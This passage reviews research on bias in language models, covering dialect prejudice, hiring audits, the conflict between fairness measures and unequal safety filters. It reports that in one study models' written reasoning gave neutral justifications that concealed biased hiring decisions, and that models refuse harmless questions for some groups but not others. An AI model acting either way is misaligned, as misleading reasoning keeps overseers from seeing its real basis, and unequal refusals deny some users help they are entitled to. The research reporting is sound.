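The problem also affected a newer commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. About 95 in 100 of its decisions about education fitted the stereotype, a score of 0.91 on a scale where 1 means that all of them do. This probably exaggerates the effect that dialect would have in practice, because the models had to divide the two jobs between two people about whom they knew almost nothing else, while a recruiter's model would also see their qualifications. Most people also write job applications in the standard language, so the risk is greater where a model reads chat messages or social media posts.

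Other researchers have tested how model size affects stereotypes about race, sex, age and disability. They distinguish explicit bias, which appears when a model gives an opinion about a group directly, from implicit bias, which appears in indirect tasks such as pairing names with words. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that larger Llama models from Meta had less explicit bias but more implicit bias. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) reports the same pattern across four generations of OpenAI's models. GPT-3 showed explicit bias in all 12 cases and GPT-4-turbo in none, but implicit bias increased, which a developer testing only for explicit bias would have missed.

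In *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), the open model with the most implicit bias was a large one, Llama-3.3-70B. But the closed commercial models made associations that were less stereotyped than those of the open models, which would not be expected if bias simply grew with capability.

Reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, can also reduce implicit bias. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to assign names such as Ben and Julia to words about careers and families, and ran similar tests for 14 other stereotypes. A score of 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype, and 0 means no bias. Turning on reasoning cut the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, while GPT-4.1, which does not reason by default, scored 0.41.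 The scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 hardly changed. Reasoning is one of the main ways models have become more capable, so in two of the four families a gain in capability came with less bias. However, pairing words in a test is very different from making a decision about a person.

### Hiring audits

Audits that use whole job applications more closely resemble real hiring decisions. Gao and colleagues found that the 2023 model they tested favoured White-coded names, while most later models favoured Black-coded names. They also traced the change within model families. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini favoured Black-coded names by 0.61 percentage points in 2024, but GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap in 2026. Bias did not increase with size in the Llama family, where the 8-billion-parameter model favoured Black-coded names by 3 percentage points and a later 70-billion-parameter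 model showed no clear gap.

The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected for the old bias, though they did not test this. They mostly tested the developers' smaller and cheaper models, with reasoning switched off in the GPT-5 family, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models.

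Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed how much such results depend on the setting. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash were almost unbiased when they judged CVs under a simple prompt with an instruction not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks then kept the instruction but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications and did not reveal the bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) similarly found that five models favoured women in a Japanese setting, even when instructed to disregard names and gender.

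Models can still favour men when estimating pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, varying the candidate's apparent sex and ethnic group but not their work history, education or skills. Five models estimated a salary for each version, in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899.

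Part of that gap came from the adjectives used, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), job adverts that stressed qualities such as assertiveness lowered the scores that six open models gave to women, and coded hints of exclusion lowered the scores of non-White candidates. However, the main cause of the lower scores was an explicit label stating the candidate's group, which few real applications have.

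These results do not support a general rule that discrimination grows with capability. Prejudice against dialects has grown with size in several model families, whereas gaps between Black-coded and White-coded names have changed direction or disappeared in newer models. For the EU Code, whether discrimination falls within the definition could therefore depend on the kind of discrimination. A developer might find that its new model has the same callback gap as its old one but treats dialect speakers worse. If "specific" refers to the level of risk, as Hacker and colleagues think, the dialect bias would be much easier to bring within the definition than the callback gap. The developer would have to run both tests to find this out, which is a reason to require them without assuming that either bias has grown.

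### Two fair rates and one unfair one

A limit on bias also requires a way to measure bias. The fairness measures in NIST's Generative AI Profile can conflict on how many people a model should approve, and error measures can also conflict with each other.

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to check 1,000 claims from each of two groups and flag some for fraud investigation. Half of the first group's claims are fraudulent and a fifth of the second group's are. These rates are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.

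| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 500 | 200 |
| Fraudulent claims that the model flags | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Honest claims that the model flags | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Share of honest claimants flagged | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

An honest claimant in the first group is four times as likely to be investigated as one in the second. The office can still say that the model treats the groups equally, because it catches the same share of fraud in each and its flags are equally reliable.

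Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that no amount of tuning can avoid this kind of conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group's claims that are fraudulent, *v* the share of flags that are correct, and *c* the share of fraud that the model catches. Then:

False alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

This gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for the first group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for the second. If *v* and *c* are the same for both groups, the false alarm rate depends only on *p*, so groups with different fraud rates must have different false alarm rates, except in trivial cases such as a model whose flags are always correct.

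If the office required a 5% false alarm rate for both groups and also wanted 80% of flags to be correct, it would catch only 100 of the first group's 500 fraudulent claims, down from 400. If it instead accepted a 20% false alarm rate for both groups, it could still catch 80% of the fraud in each, but only half of the second group's flags would be correct.

Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were true, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white ones. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result around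 the same time for tools that give scores instead of flags.

A framework that banned "gaps of more than five points" would therefore be ambiguous. The benefits model has no gap on two measures and a gap of 15 points on the other. The drafters would have to choose which measure to use, and that would depend on whether they cared more about honest claimants or the reliability of the flags, which is not a statistical question.

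But the theorem does not rule out every limit. Matched job applications avoid the problem because the two applicants differ only in name, so the model has no difference in qualifications to reflect. A callback gap that persists over thousands of pairs is bias on almost any definition. Gao and colleagues used 24,024 pairs per model and measured GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap to within about 0.3 percentage points, precise enough to enforce a limit of, say, one point.

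### Whether the tests measure real harm

A precise result can still mislead if the test has little to do with how people use the model. Blodgett and colleagues made a broader version of this criticism in 2020, when they surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found the papers' motivations vague. A year later they found unstated assumptions in four bias benchmarks, as Keita and colleagues note in their review of the field.

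Newer work suggests the criticism still applies. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three abstract tests of stereotypes about gender and occupation with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, describing imaginary users and making exercises for English learners. Among seven models, the one that looked least biased on the abstract tests did best on the realistic tasks no more often than chance. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025) compared three widely used methods, using the same groups and number of questions for each, and concluded that the benchmarks may themselves be biased.

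The format of the question also affects how much bias a model shows. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap in ratings between African American and standard English was larger when the models saw both versions of a tweet together than when they saw each one alone. Employers usually want to rank applicants, so a developer that tested one application at a time could underestimate the bias.

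A limit therefore has to specify the test conditions as well as the number. The models that Karvonen and Marks examined would have passed a five-point limit under the simple prompt, but some would have failed it once the prompt described a real company. A developer allowed to choose the prompt could pick one under which its model passes.

*HALF* (2025) offers a single fairness score from 0 to 100, giving more weight to uses where bias does more harm. This makes models easy to compare but can hide the most important result. If a model scored 96 in nine equally weighted areas and 46 in hiring, its average would still be 91. Giving hiring more weight would lower the average, but somebody would have to decide how much a biased rejection matters compared with, for example, biased medical advice. Setting a separate limit for each use would avoid that decision and give employers more information.

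### The comparison with weapons tests

The 2025 International AI Safety Report pointed out that measurement is weak for dual-use risks too. Developers have to infer the risk of biological weapons from proxies such as a model's skill at laboratory troubleshooting. In a hiring test, they can observe the harmful decision directly, though the applicants are invented.

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five tests of harmful behaviour on 13 open models. The tests agreed less on a category that combined hate, harassment and violence than on concrete harms such as fraud, so a model's score for hate may depend heavily on the choice of test. This is another reason for a threat profile to describe a specific act, such as sending threats to a councillor, rather than hateful content in general.

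Weapons tests have one advantage over bias tests, which is that a model that knows less about making weapons is safer, so a developer that distrusts its tests can set a low threshold to leave a margin for error. It can't leave a similar margin for bias, because a model that stops favouring one group may start to favour another, as the hiring audits suggest has happened. The developer has to keep the gap between groups close to zero in both directions, which takes larger tests and repeated checks after each round of training.

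Some evidence also suggests that developers can meet such a limit. Karvonen and Marks compared a model's internal activity on texts about different groups and found the direction in which it differed by race or sex. While the model judged applications, they moved its activity to the midpoint along that direction, so it carried less information about the applicant's group. In the open models they altered this way, the gaps between groups usually fell below one percentage point and always below 2.5. Scores on a test of general knowledge dropped by less than 0.5% for two of the models and by 1% to 3.7% for Google's Gemma 3 models. An employer that rents access to a closed model cannot make this correction itself, because only the developer can reach the model's internal activity.

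The evidence supports limits on specific kinds of discrimination, such as a maximum callback gap in a standard set of realistic hiring tests. It does not support a single limit on bias as a whole, because there is no agreed measure of overall bias. Companies could publish the specific limits as release criteria, much as they do for cyberattacks, or as conditions for allowing a model's use in hiring.

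### Unequal safeguards

Developers filter training data partly to remove harmful material, but filters can discard material associated with some groups at higher rates than others. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited a filter for a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images. The filter uses CLIP, a model from OpenAI, to score how well each caption fits its image, and keeps roughly the best-scoring 30%. It was more likely to discard material associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries. Some of these groups were already scarce in the collection, so the filter made the imbalance worse.

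CDT and Data & Society warned NIST about filters like this one, but the audit is only indirect evidence about safeguards. The CLIP filter selects for quality, not safety. A separate filter was supposed to remove sexual images, but Hong and colleagues found that many remained. They did not measure whether this safeguard's failures affected some groups more than others, and they studied the data rather than the models that developers later trained on it.

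Similar evidence exists for text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises research showing that filters remove African American English disproportionately, and that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections. The low share must partly reflect how little of the web is in the dialect before filtering.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score possible answers according to what people are likely to prefer. Developers often use these scores in training to help teach the main model what is helpful and what is harmful. Reward models were on average 4% less accurate at predicting people's preferences when the texts were in African American English. They often gave such texts lower scores than equivalent ones in standard English, and steered conversations towards standard English even when the user wrote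 in the dialect. The study measured preferences, so its results don't show how often a finished chatbot wrongly refuses a request.

Moderation has a longer record of unequal errors. Bui and colleagues cite two 2019 studies in which hate speech classifiers were more likely to flag text in African American English. A user whose ordinary messages repeatedly trigger such a filter loses part of the service and may look like a repeat offender to a developer that closes accounts after several warnings.

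Models can also show bias in which questions they refuse. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models with realistic questions that differ only in the group they mention, and records when a model answers for one group but refuses for another. Every model showed bias in some scenarios. Ordinary misuse tests can miss unequal refusals because they count refusals of harmful requests and seldom check whether the model also refuses harmless ones. If a model explains the history of Christian marriage but refuses the same question about Muslim marriage, the refusal prevents no harm.

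Chouldechova's theorem applies to safeguards as well as to benefit claims. Suppose threats are more common in one language than in another, and a filter catches the same share of threats in both. If the same share of its flags are correct in each language, it will wrongly block a larger share of harmless messages in the first. Since a framework cannot sensibly require every error rate to be equal, it can instead require developers to report how much abuse a safeguard misses and how much harmless material it blocks in the main languages and dialects of their users.

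Such reports would be useful even in a framework that leaves out discrimination. Suppose a developer accurately reports that its filter catches 95% of violent threats, but the filter catches 97% of those in English and 60% of those in Somali. Somali speakers would learn very little from the overall figure about how well the filter protects them.
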